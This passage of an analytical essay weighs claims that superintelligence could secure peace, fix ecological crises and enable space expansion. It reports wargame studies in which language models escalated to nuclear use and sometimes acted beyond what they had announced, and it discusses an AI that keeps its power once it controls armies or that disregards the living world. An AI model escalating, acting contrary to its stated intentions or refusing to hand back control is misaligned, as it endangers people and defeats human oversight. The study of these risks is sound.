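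Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly works under water, only low-frequency sound travels far, and the seas are getting noisier as shipping increases. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither crew has noticed the other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, detectors that pick up the magnetism of steel hulls, and satellites that look for tiny wakes on the surface. It could also direct fleets of underwater drones. But most such drones don't last long at sea, covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them, and the other side would respond, perhaps by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

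The attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same moment. Suppose a rival has ten at sea and a new system has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one (the numbers are invented). If the chances are independent, the system would find all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. For a 99 per cent chance of finding all ten, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker would need to destroy the land-based missiles too, including those that Russia and China move on trucks and hide in tunnels and under bridges. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where all of China's weapons were. That report could not be fully tested without starting the war.

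History offers some support. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, but it didn't attack. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues instead that a large lead in AI might allow a surprise attack that cripples an enemy's nuclear forces. Such an attack could start and finish a great-power war within hours. The strategist Edward Geist, however, thinks AI could help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he argues that AI could be a "fog of war machine",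 better at deceiving an enemy than at seeing through the deception.

The disagreement is largely about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect states to answer each new way of finding weapons with a new way of hiding them, which takes time. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff in AI could change this. Stefanick's twenty years would shrink to two if all the relevant research and construction went ten times faster, but construction probably would not speed up that much. A rival would also notice somebody filling the oceans with sensors, just as it would notice a large new missile-defence system on the ground or in space.

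An attack on command networks seems the more worrying route, because it requires much less construction and today's AI is already very good at breaking into computers. Countries can guard against it. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed, so even a perfect attack on communications might not prevent retaliation. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore seem right about the coming years. Their argument gets much weaker if one country gains superintelligence well before the others.

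Deterrence could also survive but become more dangerous. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed the two, summarises their fear that AI could lead to arms races, riskier nuclear postures and less time to respond. Merely fearing the loss of its second strike could lead a government to do something reckless, and it might keep more missiles ready for immediate launch. Soviet warning systems falsely reported an attack in 1983, and in 1995 Russian ones mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a nuclear missile. In both cases, the people in charge had time to doubt the alarm. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations over the Cuban missile crisis, later thought the group would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within a day.

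### A democratic lead or a threat of sabotage

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies should get ahead in AI and stay ahead, at least for a while. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's other benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually stop competing and accept the offer.

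The offer is the best part of the plan, since it gives other countries something to lose by fighting. But the plan has a problem with timing. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right, Russia and China would keep their second strike, and military superiority would not make them give way on anything they cared about enough. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has only limited influence over Russia. If Winter-Levy and Lalwani are wrong, the coalition might be able to disarm its rivals, and the rivals would have a strong reason to act before it could. They would also have to trust the coalition to keep sharing once nobody could make it do so. Amodei could answer that somebody will probably get ahead anyway, and that it should be the democracies. That may be so, but it is an argument about who should win the race and doesn't make the race less likely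 to start a war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, starts from the rivals' fear. Its central idea is "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one great power tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, the others sabotage its project. They might begin with cyberattacks that ruin a model's training and go as far as bombing data centres. Each country knows that the others can do this, which should deter it from trying. According to Perry World House, the three see the strategy as the only way for great powers to avoid dangerous instability.

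In Fearon's terms, sabotage gives a country that is falling behind a less destructive option than war. It could also make a promise to go slowly more believable, because rivals could punish any country that broke it. These are real advantages, and governments might well try sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails on an important point, though, because nuclear retaliation follows an explosion that nobody can miss, while sabotage has to come before the superintelligence does. A government would have to guess from outside a data centre how close the people inside were. If progress came mainly from better algorithms, as in a software intelligence explosion, there might be little to see until it was too late. Acting too early could cause the crisis that the threat was meant to prevent, because the attacked country may not treat the sabotage as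 a limited response. Sabotage may also only buy time, since the attacked country could rebuild underground or scatter its computers, and would then have a grievance. Threats of sabotage would work best alongside an agreement on what each side may build and some way to check it, because governments would then have less to guess.

### Language models in nuclear crises

The hope for peace often includes the idea that AI would be calmer than people in a crisis. Researchers have tested this with language models, though the models were far from superintelligent. In an early and much-cited experiment, published by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, models played the leaders of invented countries. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases their arms races ended in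 nuclear attacks.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. Across 21 games and 329 turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely modelled on those of the Cold War. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended and then secretly chose an action, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the game's simulated accidents escalated to all-out war.

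Threats seldom worked. After one side made a nuclear move, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but often went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one.

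The game's rules explain some of these alarming results. Whichever side escalated more on a turn gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright, so conceding was close to choosing to lose. Kennedy and Khrushchev did not expect an automatic gain from escalating further than the other. One leader in the game was also instructed to be unpredictable and fond of risk, and in some scenarios the attacker was told that its chance might never come again. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

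Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, asked more questions in a simpler way. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them crises in which the model had to advise a nuclear-armed state. They varied the countries and wording and asked each question five times, which gave them about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. They chose threats more often, between 8 and 22 per cent of the time depending on the model. Models gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent they chose a nuclear option in only some of the attempts. They chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect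 the countries' real policies.

Even the language a model is prompted in or reasons in can change whether it launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single move in what the instructions called an academic game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. It also launched less often when asked to reason in Japanese about an English prompt. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

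GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the newer experiments. It used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's experiment, in at least 93 per cent of runs in every condition Touchent tried, and in less than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the model had many chances to fire in a long game but only one when answering a question. Still, differences this large suggest that the results depended as much on each experiment's rules as on the model's character.

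So the games can't show how likely a real AI adviser would be to start a nuclear war, or what a superintelligence would do. None of the three has a human group for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national-security experts, in a war game between the United States and China without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The three games do show that restraint in one situation is poor evidence of restraint in another. A model that a government tested in calm conditions could behave very differently under a deadline, when the government would most need its advice.

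Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but advice from AI can still influence those decisions. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that people under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, and that commanders might have to choose from a list of options that leaves out the most creative ones. If Payne's models had drawn up such a list, they would presumably have left out the concessions.

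### Whether people would fight the handover

Even if no country attacks another during the race to build superintelligence, and somebody builds one good enough to run the world, people might go to war over whether to let it. Torres (2026) raises this possibility in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, against writers who hope that humanity will hand power to wise and trustworthy AIs. Émile Torres, a philosopher and a fierce critic of these writers, argues that they have not thought about how the transition would go. Torres estimates that nearly all of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people do not want AI to take over, so a tiny minority would be deciding everyone else's future. Torres presents violence as a possibility and supports only debate and persuasion as a response.

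The premise is an exaggeration, since Torres cites no survey for it, but most people probably would refuse if asked today. The danger also fits Fearon's theory. People who expect to lose all their power next year, and who don't trust the promises of those taking it, have a reason to resist while they still can, and some of these people govern countries with nuclear weapons.

Defenders of the handover can reply that they never meant to impose it. In *AI 2040*, the plan that Torres attacks, people hand over power willingly. They might do so one task at a time, after AI had run hospitals and courts better than officials for years, and they could keep the right to take each task back. Torres doubts that people will come round to the idea, and may be right, but a plan that depends on consent would then stop. People also put up with many changes they dislike without taking up arms. On this view,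 Torres has a good argument against forcing superintelligent rule on people, but a much weaker one against using superintelligence to forecast, mediate and inspect.

The reply depends on people being able to take their power back. That would be easy enough while the AI ran only hospitals. Once it also ran the armies and the police, its promise to step down would be no more reliable than B's promise to share the province, because nobody could enforce it.

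## Judging the hope that superintelligence would prevent ecological catastrophe

Suppose a town discovers that its lead pipes are poisoning the water. Someone must work out which new pipes are safe, someone must dig up every street to lay them, and the residents must agree to the work and decide who pays. A brilliant chemist could help a lot with choosing the pipes, a little with the digging, and hardly at all with settling who pays.

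Preventing ecological catastrophe involves three tasks: finding technical solutions, deploying them and agreeing to use them. When Altman writes of "fixing the climate", he does not distinguish between these tasks. So far AI has helped a good deal in finding solutions, less in deploying them and very little in reaching agreement.

The world is already making some progress on climate change without superintelligence. The International Energy Agency thinks that carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. But its latest outlook still has the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century (Evans, 2026, *'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*). Warming could still return to 1.5°C by 2100, but only after decades above it. Warming of 2.4°C would probably not threaten human survival, but it could wipe out many species, and wealth may not bring them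 back.

### Finding solutions

Almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 depend on technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations in 2023. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) takes this estimate from the IEA and argues that AI could speed up the missing discoveries. Google DeepMind's GNoME system, for example, proposed more than two million crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had previously identified. Some of these might make better batteries or solar cells, but researchers still have to make and test each material. When the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's results in 2024, they found little that was at once new, credible and useful.

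AI has also made progress on fusion power without solving it. A fusion reactor uses magnets to hold gas at more than 100 million degrees, and the gas can become unstable in a fraction of a second. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss researchers trained an AI in a simulator and then let it control the magnets of an experimental reactor in Lausanne. Two years later, a Princeton-led team reported an AI that could predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the gas away from it. But a power station also needs walls that survive years of bombardment by neutrons, and better control of the gas doesn't provide them.

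AI has made more progress in weather forecasting, because forecasters have decades of data to learn from and can check their predictions within days. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its conventional one. The AI model was up to 20 per cent better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Google now issues flood warnings in more than 80 countries, up to five days ahead. These warnings can save many lives, but they don't slow the warming that makes floods worse.

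AI also helps ecologists monitor wildlife and forests. Google's SpeciesNet, which became freely available in 2025, sorts photographs from automatic wildlife cameras into about 2,000 categories, work that used to take people months. Other systems use satellite images to track the loss of wildlife after forest fires, or to estimate how much water treetops hold and therefore which forests might burn next. This information helps people see where to act, but a ranger or a government still has to take action.

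Superintelligence might do far more than any of these systems, but it would probably achieve least in fields where experiments are slow, such as ecology. Few people have tried to estimate how long specific inventions would take. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), researchers at Epoch AI could name only one public attempt that accounted for abundant AI labour in the engineering, Binder's study of solar power. Predictions that superintelligence would quickly restore the oceans, for example, therefore have much less support than the predictions about energy.

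### Deploying them, and what the computers cost

Stern and colleagues estimate that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. They looked at three sectors that together produce about half of the world's emissions.

| Sector | What AI is assumed to achieve by 2035 | Yearly cut, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more from the same equipment | 1.8 |
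| Meat and dairy | Substitutes take 18–33% of the market, or 27–50% in the most ambitious case, instead of 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More shared journeys, and electric vehicles' share rises by a further 25–28 percentage points | 0.5–0.6 |

At the top of the range, more than half of the total comes from food. AI would have to find better-tasting proteins and make the substitutes as cheap as real meat and cheese within nine years. Stern and colleagues estimated this by scoring each product on price, appeal and ease of access, and matching the scores to the adoption curves of earlier technologies. The estimate in tonnes therefore depends partly on a judgement about how much AI will improve the taste of products such as imitation cheese. The electricity estimate seems more reliable, since better forecasts of wind and demand already help grid operators. In 2019 DeepMind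 reported that its forecasts had raised the value of wind power by about 20 per cent. The IEA estimates that AI could free 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity on existing power lines.

The IEA's own estimate of the savings is lower. Its *AI and climate change* calculates that wide adoption of existing AI tools in industry, transport and buildings could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions. The estimate excludes food and any breakthroughs. The IEA called the cut "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change", as quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

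The emissions from AI's electricity use must be subtracted from these savings. The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects 950 by 2030, or about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. It puts their emissions at about 0.35 billion tonnes in 2035. Stern and colleagues give a range of 0.4 to 1.6 billion, partly because their faster scenarios assume more growth than the IEA does. Even 1.6 billion is half of their lowest estimate of the savings.

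Today's AI could prevent considerably more emissions than it causes, but the emissions are much more certain than the savings. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend far more in 2026, while the IEA saw "no momentum" that would ensure wide adoption of the energy-saving tools. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Many also lack usable data or run equipment too old to connect to a computer. Stern and colleagues left out the help AI gives to polluting industries. For example, software that finds gas leaks can presumably also help companies find more gas.

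Superintelligence with capable robots could change deployment much more than discovery. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4: Cheap Power*, Binder designs a solar power system to be built as fast as possible, with thin panels that need to last only a year. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to produce as much energy as was used to make it. After allowing for factories and delays, he finds that it could double in size in roughly ten days to a month. Eighteen terawatts of it, close to the world's present energy use, would need 16 million tonnes of copper, less than 2 per cent of known reserves.

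Binder's design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and other industries might hold back the robots that have to install it. But even if his estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, robots could replace fossil fuels within decades once the factories exist. This is the best ecological case for superintelligence. Machinery that can double the power supply in weeks is also dangerous, because nothing inherent in it would stop the growth at eighteen terawatts.

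### Why efficiency may not save energy

Suppose a driver covers 10,000 kilometres a year and buys a car that needs half as much fuel per kilometre. If the driver covers the same distance, fuel use falls by half. But driving is now cheaper, so the driver may take a job further away and cover 15,000 kilometres, which cuts the saving to a quarter. At more than 20,000 kilometres, the new car burns more fuel than the old one did. Economists call this the rebound effect.

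AI itself is an example. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, because more people used AI and gave it harder tasks. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question.

The effect could spread beyond computers. Self-driving cars might choose efficient routes and still raise emissions by drawing people away from trains and buses. The savings also leave people with money to spend on other things. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035. It also estimates that well-documented AI tools could save about 3 per cent if companies overcame the barriers to using them, so the two effects could roughly cancel.

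Rebound does not always wipe out an energy saving. People heat their homes only until they are comfortable. Stern and colleagues note that energy saved in one place could run machines that capture carbon. Extra energy use also doesn't raise emissions much if the energy is clean. The IEA expects energy policy and technology to matter far more than AI-driven growth. A binding limit would hold down emissions however cheap energy became, but governments would have to agree on one.

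### Agreeing to act

At their climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, governments failed to adopt even a modest target of 35 per cent electrification by 2035. The technology was already available. Electric cars and heat pumps work, and many countries are buying them quickly. Self-interest was bringing about some of the change that the conference could not agree on. Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, told Evans that the energy crisis around the Strait of Hormuz was "turbocharging" the shift, because countries want energy that nobody can cut off.

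This suggests that AI would help mainly by making agreement less necessary. A government needs no treaty to choose solar power once it is the cheapest and safest option. Meat substitutes might also replace meat without a treaty if they became good enough. But this would not happen where ecological destruction stays profitable. In fishing, for example, better AI would help biologists count the remaining tuna, but it would help fleets catch them just as readily.

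AI can still help countries negotiate a treaty. Annika Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to study about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries, and found 63 cases in which emissions had fallen sharply. Satellites and AI can also detect methane leaks that companies or countries would rather hide. Knowing what works and who is cheating makes a treaty easier to write and enforce. But a country that lives by selling oil may understand the evidence and still refuse to sign, because the treaty would make it poorer. Somebody would have to compensate it. A superintelligence might make the world rich enough to do so easily, but whoever controlled the new wealth would have to be willing to pay.

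### The heat limit

Even if humanity does all this and every power station on Earth is clean, energy use could still overheat the planet. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's motion warms its brakes and the air around it, and a computer turns practically all its electricity into heat. Earth can lose this extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

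Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres, so the heat comes to

20 trillion watts ÷ 510 trillion square metres ≈ 0.04 watts per square metre

Waste heat from human energy use is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, too little to matter for the global climate. If energy use rose a hundredfold, it would be about 4 watts per square metre, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. On the range that Ord cites, this would eventually warm the world by about 2.5 to 4°C, even without carbon emissions. Fusion power would cause this warming too, and coal would add more through its carbon emissions.

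A hundredfold rise takes between six and seven doublings, since 2^6.64 = 100. How soon it comes depends on the pace:

| Energy use doubles every | Source of the pace | Time to a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years | Steady growth of 2% a year | about 230 years |
| 4 years | Binder's estimate for electricity at the start of the robot economy | about 27 years |
| 17 months | Binder's limit for a robot economy on today's solar technology | just under 10 years |
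| 1 year | Binder's main estimate for output, if energy use keeps pace | under 7 years |

In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam calculate that energy use growing by just 1 per cent a year could make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years. If energy use doubled every year, waste heat would become a problem almost at once. Three years after reaching a hundred times today's level, it would exceed 30 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

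The calculation may overstate the danger. Output might grow faster than energy use, as it has in many rich countries. Temperatures would lag behind energy use because the oceans take decades to warm. Waste heat also stops when the machines do, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a civilisation that used too much energy could recover more quickly.

People also need far less energy than this to live well. An average American uses about 10 kilowatts, counting fuel, factories and everything else. If all 8.3 billion people used that much, the total would be 83 terawatts, or about 0.16 watts per square metre. A hundredfold rise in world energy use would give each person some 240 kilowatts, and it is hard to see what most people would do with it. Nearly all the growth beyond what a comfortable life for everyone requires would have to serve something else, such as computing,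 weapons or building more machines.

Restraint could therefore require little sacrifice of human comfort, but competition between countries may make it unstable, as Binder also argues in Forethought's podcast episode *How fast is post-AGI growth*. Heat adds to the instability because each country gets the whole benefit of its own factories, while the warming they cause spreads to everyone. Climate diplomacy has moved slowly. Antalya was the 31st UN climate conference, and yearly doubling would leave time for about six more.

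### Energy that adds no heat, and the case for leaving Earth

Some energy sources largely avoid the limit because they use energy that would have turned into heat on Earth anyway. Wind farms, dams and tidal plants take energy from moving air and water that would otherwise lose it to friction, but all three sources are too small to supply a hundredfold rise. Sunlight is plentiful enough, and a solar panel on a dark roof adds little heat because the roof would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

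Solar panels in deserts can add heat to the planet because they absorb more sunlight than the sand they cover. Suppose bright sand absorbs 65 of every 100 units of sunlight, while a dark panel absorbs 90 and turns 25 of them into electricity. The electricity becomes heat wherever people use it, so all 90 units end up as heat. The panel has therefore added 25 units of heat, as much as the electricity it supplied. These are round numbers, and paler panels would add less heat. Panels over a dark forest would also add much less, but installing them would require cutting down the forest.

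Land is the next limit. Binder calculates that his system would yield about 6,000 terawatts if it covered all the land on Earth, around 300 times what humanity uses now. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in a little over eight years, less than two years after passing the hundredfold mark. Solar power would therefore delay the problem only briefly with growth this fast, and it would have to cover every field and forest in the world to do so.

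Moving only the power stations into space would not stop waste heat from warming Earth. Sunlight that a satellite collects and beams down would mostly have missed Earth, so it adds heat just as a reactor does. The factories and computers that use the energy would have to move as well. In space they could radiate their heat away without warming Earth, and they would have far more sunlight to draw on. This is a good argument for moving heavy industry off the planet, perhaps starting with data centres in orbit, but it applies only if energy use doubles many more times. If energy use levelled off at four or five times its present level, civilisation could stay on Earth without coming near the limit.

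### Cooling the planet on purpose

A government that wanted to keep its factories on Earth might try to block some sunlight instead. The best-studied method of geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate) is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Volcanoes do this naturally. Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991 and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two.

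Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre on average, so offsetting 4 watts means reflecting roughly another 1.7 per cent of it. AI could make the spraying safer by running many more simulations of its effects on rainfall and adjusting it every few weeks as measurements came in. But the method would still need testing on the only climate we have, and a mistake might take years to show up against ordinary variation in the weather.

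The particles would also lower only the temperature. The oceans would keep growing more acidic as long as carbon dioxide built up. If a war stopped the spraying, much of the hidden warming could return within a decade or so, far faster than most ecosystems could adapt. Geoengineering also can't keep up with continued growth. Offsetting 30 watts per square metre of waste heat would mean blocking an eighth of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs, which would leave less light for plants and solar panels.

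Countries would find it at least as hard to agree on dimming the sun as on cutting emissions, because a single large country could probably afford to dim it for the whole world, while cutting emissions takes nearly everybody. Russia might prefer a warmer planet than India does. If the monsoon failed after India's neighbour began spraying, Indians would want to know whether the spraying had caused it. An AI might give the right answer, but both governments would have to trust it, as they would have to trust an AI mediator in a territorial dispute.

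### New biological hazards

Faster science could also create new ecological dangers, of which mirror life is perhaps the most worrying. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same forms. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made yet, would be built from the opposite ones.

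In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards creating mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through soil and water worldwide, including on remote islands that a nuclear war would probably spare.

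The scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would take great effort to make. AI that sped up biology could reduce both the time and the effort, leaving governments less time to act on the warning. AI could also help with defence, by spotting an outbreak early or designing drugs. But a drug for people would not save wild plants, and nobody could treat every species in a rainforest. Prevention looks much more promising than cure. Hardly anyone stands to gain from making mirror bacteria, so agreement should be easier than over oil.

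### Machines that can do without the living world

People have a strong practical reason to protect nature, because they need breathable air, crops and survivable temperatures. AI systems need electricity, materials and a way to shed heat. Computer chips work at temperatures that would kill a forest, and oxygen and moisture mostly just corrode machinery. AI now depends on the living world indirectly, because the people who build and repair its equipment need food, but that dependence would end if robots did this work.

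An AI could destroy living things without hating them. If its goal required more and more energy and gave no weight to the damage, it would keep building past the heat limit, much as people have drained marshes without any ill will towards the animals in them. An AI that valued the living world, or obeyed people who did, would stop earlier. The fate of the biosphere would then depend on those values, whereas today people also have a reason to protect it because they need it for food.

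People could also lose their practical reason to protect forests. If factories made all their food and cleaned their air, they could survive without forests. But they would no longer need to clear forests for farmland. Farming now takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, most of it for livestock. Factories that made good, cheap meat and milk could free an area larger than Africa for forests and grassland to return. That land would also suit solar panels, though. In Binder's design, panels take only days to generate as much energy as was used to make them, while a forest takes decades to grow back.

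## Judging the hope of expansion into space

No human has travelled beyond the neighbourhood of the Moon, but machines have flown past every planet in the solar system. People need air, water, food, warmth and usually a way home. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) points out that a colony bound for another star would also have to carry heavy shielding, medical care and a working government. A machine could do without nearly all of this. It could lie dormant for centuries, and its makers could launch thousands of copies knowing that most would fail.

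Machines can also tolerate more radiation than people can. Google fired protons at one of its AI chips and found no permanent faults at doses up to 15,000 rads, about thirty times the amount that would usually kill a person. The chip's memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), but standard error-correcting codes can fix most such faults.

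Distance is a harder problem. Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977, would take more than 70,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. Ivliev calculates that 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about half a day's output from a large power station, could accelerate a 10-kilogram probe to 1 per cent of the speed of light. At that speed it would reach the nearest star in about four centuries and could cross the galaxy in ten million years.

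AI matters most after the probe arrives. A probe that builds what it needs from local rock has to bring only tools and instructions. But even at the nearest star, it would wait more than eight years for an answer to a radio message to Earth, so it would have to find ore, repair a jammed drill and redesign a failed furnace by itself. To do that, it would need an AI with something like the abilities of a skilled engineer.

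### A design for reaching other galaxies

Physics partly determines how far such machines could spread. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a design for sending them to other galaxies. Their two general assumptions were that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that people can do. Nature already has self-copying factories such as the acorn, which weighs a few grams at most, runs on sunlight and builds an oak that makes more acorns.

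The project begins on Mercury with one square kilometre of solar panels. These power machines that dig up rock and launch it into space along electromagnetic tracks. Factories in space turn the rock into solar collectors, made of thin mirrors and generators, which orbit the Sun and beam power back to Mercury for more digging. Eventually the collectors surround the Sun in a "Dyson swarm", named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, and half the planet is suitable for making collectors. They also allow five years to turn rock into a working collector. On these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years, removing most of it in the last four.

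The swarm would have to double in area about 55 times, or once every seven months. Energy would hardly slow this growth, because a collector would gather enough in under three days to lift the raw material for another. The five years of processing matter far more. If processing took ten years, the whole project would take roughly fifty or sixty years.

Next, fixed electromagnetic guns powered by the swarm would launch probes straight at other galaxies. Each probe would carry a 30-gram self-copying factory, including its AI, and a rocket for slowing down, which makes up nearly all the weight. On arrival, the factory would land on an asteroid and build larger machines, then a new swarm, which would send probes to the other stars of that galaxy.

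| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Rocket for slowing down | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time the swarm must run to launch them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2 hours 20 minutes |

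Faster probes reach more galaxies because the universe is expanding, and a slow probe would never catch up with the distant ones. If the self-copying factory weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would use between about 900 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output. Armstrong and Sandberg take the 500-tonne figure from a cautious 1980 design for a factory that needed 500 years to copy itself.

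They consider the rockets and the dust between galaxies the weakest parts of the design. The fission rocket has to extract 90 per cent of the energy available in its uranium. At 50 per cent, its launch mass would rise about a hundredfold, to roughly 3,500 tonnes. Even then, the swarm could launch all the probes with two days of its output.

Dust is a bigger problem. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with roughly the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg expect about one probe in thirty to survive the longest journeys, so they plan on forty per galaxy. With ten times as much dust, their formula would give about 700 trillion per galaxy. Slower probes face much less danger. The calculation also assumes that every probe has a cross-section of only one square centimetre. With that cross-section, thirty-five tonnes of solid uranium would form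 a needle about 18 kilometres long. A wider probe would hit far more dust and need a shield of some kind, which Armstrong and Sandberg discuss but leave out of their calculation.

It's also hard to believe that the machines would still work after the longest journeys, which last billions of years. Nobody has built a machine that still runs after a thousand years. The case for reaching nearby stars is much stronger, because it doesn't require such extreme speeds or distances. Dismantling Mercury, which matters most for the coming centuries, requires no travel between stars.

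### The Sun's output and the missing engineering

The Sun emits about 380 trillion trillion watts, and humanity uses about 20 trillion. Dividing one by the other gives

3.8 × 10²⁶ watts ÷ 2 × 10¹³ watts ≈ 1.9 × 10¹³

or roughly 20 trillion times present human energy use. That is 44 doublings away, since 2⁴⁴ is about 18 trillion. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, the 44 doublings would take about 1,500 years. If it doubled every year, as Binder expects of a robot economy's output, they would take 44 years.

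All the sunlight that strikes Earth would cover only the first 13 doublings of energy use, and the heat limit comes even sooner, so the rest would have to happen in space. Almost all the growth would come in the last few doublings, and after 22 doublings humanity would still be using less than a millionth of the Sun's output.

The calculation shows how much room there is, but not how fast anyone could fill it. Binder's estimate rests on data from American industries, none of which builds factories in space. Armstrong and Sandberg thought that AI and self-copying machines could plausibly arrive "over the next few millennia". The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, thinks a fast-growing population of superhuman AIs would probably develop, within a year or two, spacecraft that approach the speed of light.

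Epoch AI would like engineers to study the gap between such forecasts. It proposes that they define one technology precisely, specify the number of AI workers, their thinking speed and the machines they control, and then estimate how long the technology would take. For Mercury, an engineer might assume a billion AIs as good as the best human engineers and estimate how soon they could have the first square kilometre of panels running. If these AIs could do it within a few years, smarter ones presumably could too, so the estimate would not depend on knowing how a superintelligence thinks.

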